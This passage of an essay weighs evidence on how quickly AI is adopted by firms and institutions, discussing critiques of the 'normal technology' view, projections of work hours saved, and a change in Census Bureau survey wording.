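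But new firms start small. One with ten employees that grows by 50% a year needs about eight years to reach 250, and firms above that size employ most American workers. A firm built around AI might, however, take a large share of a market without hiring many people, in which case headcount would be the wrong measure. That is plausible for software or marketing, but harder to imagine for hospitals and banks, which can't open without a licence.

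Other critics think that comparisons with earlier technologies fail altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer parallels than the personal computer, and that they took off within years. They did spread that quickly, partly because people could adopt them without asking anyone, so they are a good comparison for private use of AI but a poor one for its use in an insurance company. The essay's better point is that slow adoption by institutions is due to the institutions and isn't evidence about the technology, whose eventual effects could still be unlike anything before.

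theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues from generality. If AI can do everything better than a person, and if AI ends up doing every job it does better, then any new jobs it creates will go to AI too. The conclusion follows from the premises, but they contain no dates. "Ends up doing" assumes that diffusion will finish, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long it takes. They also doubt the first premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* even grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Much of the quarrel is therefore about how large the final change will be, which no adoption survey can answer.

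### What would count as evidence

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk given to historians in November 2026, called AI adoption so far totally normal, "and boring even". The speaker, who studies how people take up technologies and writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, said that hype leads some people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain, and they keep it only if it works for them. The speaker also told the historians that AI tools were already known to be useful for their own research.

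Lambert (2026), who works in the AI industry, reaches a similar view in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and places it in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion, but expects it to become as fundamental to office work as electricity very soon. Adoption has been normal in the first four years, as the slow view predicts. This is also compatible with the fast view, because agents that can do a day's work have existed for only about a year.

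Some evidence that people often cite would not help settle the question. The number of users measures access. A new mathematical proof concerns invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough should not count against their thesis, nor a disappointing model in its favour. A company that blames AI for layoffs may have other reasons, and in every case Narayanan's team examined, the company was under financial pressure.

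The share of work hours saved is a better indicator, and it rose by 0.54 percentage points in the year to early 2026. If it keeps rising by that amount each year, it will reach 10% around 2040, which would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If it instead keeps growing by a third each year, as it did that year, it will reach 10% in 2031. One year of data fits both paths equally well, but they should be about half a percentage point apart by 2028 and about two and a half points apart by 2030.

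The slow view would also gain support if new models did not change the number of hours saved, if firms using the same models got very different results, or if gains appeared only after a firm had reorganised. Evidence for fast diffusion would include young companies with few employees taking a large share of accounting or insurance within a few years, or ordinary firms deploying agents in weeks because other agents had done the integration. A clear rise in productivity growth before 2030 in industries far from software would be stronger evidence, especially if it came without years of heavy spending on reorganisation.

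Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. A jump or dip in its figures after that date may reflect the new wording more than a change in firms' use of AI.
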